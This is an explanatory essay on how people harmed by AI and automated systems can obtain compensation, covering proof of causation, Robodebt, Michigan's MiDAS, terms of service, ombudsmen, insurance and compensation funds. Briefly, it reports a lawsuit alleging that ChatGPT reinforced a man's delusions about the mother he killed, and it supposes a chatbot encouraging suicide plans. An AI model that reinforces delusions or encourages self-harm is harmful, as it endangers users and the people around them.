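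The victim's own insurance may be the quickest source of money. Suppose a small firm spends $40,000 investigating a break-in, and its policy covers everything above the first $10,000. The insurer can try to recover the $30,000 it paid from the developer. The firm still loses $10,000 and may pay a higher premium the next year, although it did nothing wrong.

Chatbots can also contribute to harming people who don't use them. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions about her.

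### Why valid claims fail

Proving that an AI system caused a harm is hard when the same harm also happens without AI. Suppose 10 in every million people in some group would die by suicide in a year, and a chatbot raises this to 15. A US court normally asks whether the chatbot more likely than not caused a particular death, and on these statistics alone the chance is only one in three for each death. Without other evidence, the company would pay nothing, even though its chatbot caused five of the deaths. A family therefore needs evidence about the person who died, such as messages in which the chatbot encouraged a suicide plan.

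In benefits cases, responsibility may be divided even when the cause of the harm is clear. The two contractors that helped Michigan build MiDAS argued that they hadn't caused anyone's losses. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found enough evidence to let the claim against them continue. Two years later, a higher court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because they had not broken any clearly established law, Justia reports.

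The defendant often holds the evidence. Robodebt's victims needed a public inquiry to get documents that greatly strengthened their case. Families of chatbot users may find conversations on a phone, but the company holds its safety tests and internal warnings, which families can demand in court if the case lasts long enough.

Terms of service can stop a case from getting that far. OpenAI's standard terms for US consumers have required most disputes to go to private arbitration, which also prevents people from joining a class action. The terms limit the company's liability to $100 or what the user paid over the previous year, whichever is higher. Courts don't always enforce such limits, especially when someone has died or the claimant is a child. The terms also can't normally bind someone like Adams, who never agreed to them.

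Small losses discourage people from claiming. An error in Australian benefit calculations, separate from Robodebt, affected almost three million people and debts worth A$4.31 billion, according to the University of Sydney (2025). That averages about A$1,400 per person, and not all of the debt was necessarily wrong. A lawyer could easily cost more than one person would recover. Class actions spread that cost, but even in Michigan, where a court had approved the process and payments averaged thousands of dollars, 61% of eligible people didn't file a claim.

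The harm itself can also weaken a claim. Three people suing over MiDAS had gone bankrupt, and the contractors argued that the claims now belonged to the plaintiffs' creditors. The court let the three continue, but they had already spent time and money on the dispute.

### Could other arrangements pay people sooner?

Automatic repayment has the best record in these cases. The Australian government searched its own files for Robodebt's victims, and by the time of the first settlement it had refunded about 94% of the money it had collected. People had to register for the second settlement, and only about 28% did. The main objection is that automatic repayment misses losses the organisation has no record of, such as an eviction or Marta's late fee.

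The Dutch government added a flat sum so that most parents didn't need to prove each loss. This can overpay some people, and Dutch senators have asked how often it did. The process still wasn't quick, because officials had to decide which of the 69,000 applicants qualified.

Another proposal is to reverse the burden of proof, so that a company must show that its system didn't cause the harm. The EU's new product liability rules do this in some circumstances. Dutch law has gone further since the end of 2016 for buildings above the Groningen gas field, where gas extraction caused earthquakes. It presumes that damage typical of earthquakes came from the extraction unless the operator proves otherwise.

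The objection is that companies may pay for harm they didn't cause. In the suicide example, a company that couldn't disprove its role in any individual case would pay for all 15 deaths rather than five. A court could instead award each family a third of its losses. British judges adopted a similar approach to an asbestos-related cancer in 2006, but Parliament overruled them within months so that victims could recover in full from any responsible employer.

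An ombudsman costs claimants little and can deal with small losses. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers, and its decisions bind a company if the customer accepts them. The Dutch national ombudsman could only make recommendations, and more than three years passed between its report and the promise of €30,000. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty for agencies to help Australia's ombudsman, stronger powers for the ombudsman to obtain information, and a public body to audit automated decisions. An ombudsman's most important power is to investigate a whole system, because many people never complain.

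Compulsory insurance would help most when the company responsible is insolvent, because the insurer can still pay. Most countries require insurance for cars. Under a British law from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays an injured person first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove which component failed. Parliament passed the law before such cars were in general use, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

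The main objection to requiring insurance is that insurers may be unable to price the risk. If an agent has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million loss in a year, the expected cost is $50,000. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost is $250,000, and nobody has enough data to tell which is right. A flaw in a widely used model could also cause thousands of claims at once. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business policies. A legal requirement might therefore make cover very expensive, or stop some developers from operating, unless the government paid for losses above a certain amount.

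Compensation funds can pay even when nobody knows who caused the harm. In the UK, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses money from insurers to compensate people hit by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A similar fund could pay a company attacked by an unidentified AI agent. The United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If a listed injury appears within a set time, claimants don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. They also don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but the fund pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering.

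A fund for AI would need its own list of harms, and officials would struggle to keep the list current as systems changed. Careful developers could also object to paying for harm caused by careless ones. The fund could reduce this unfairness by charging more to developers with worse records, and by recovering its payments from an agent's developer whenever investigators can identify that developer.
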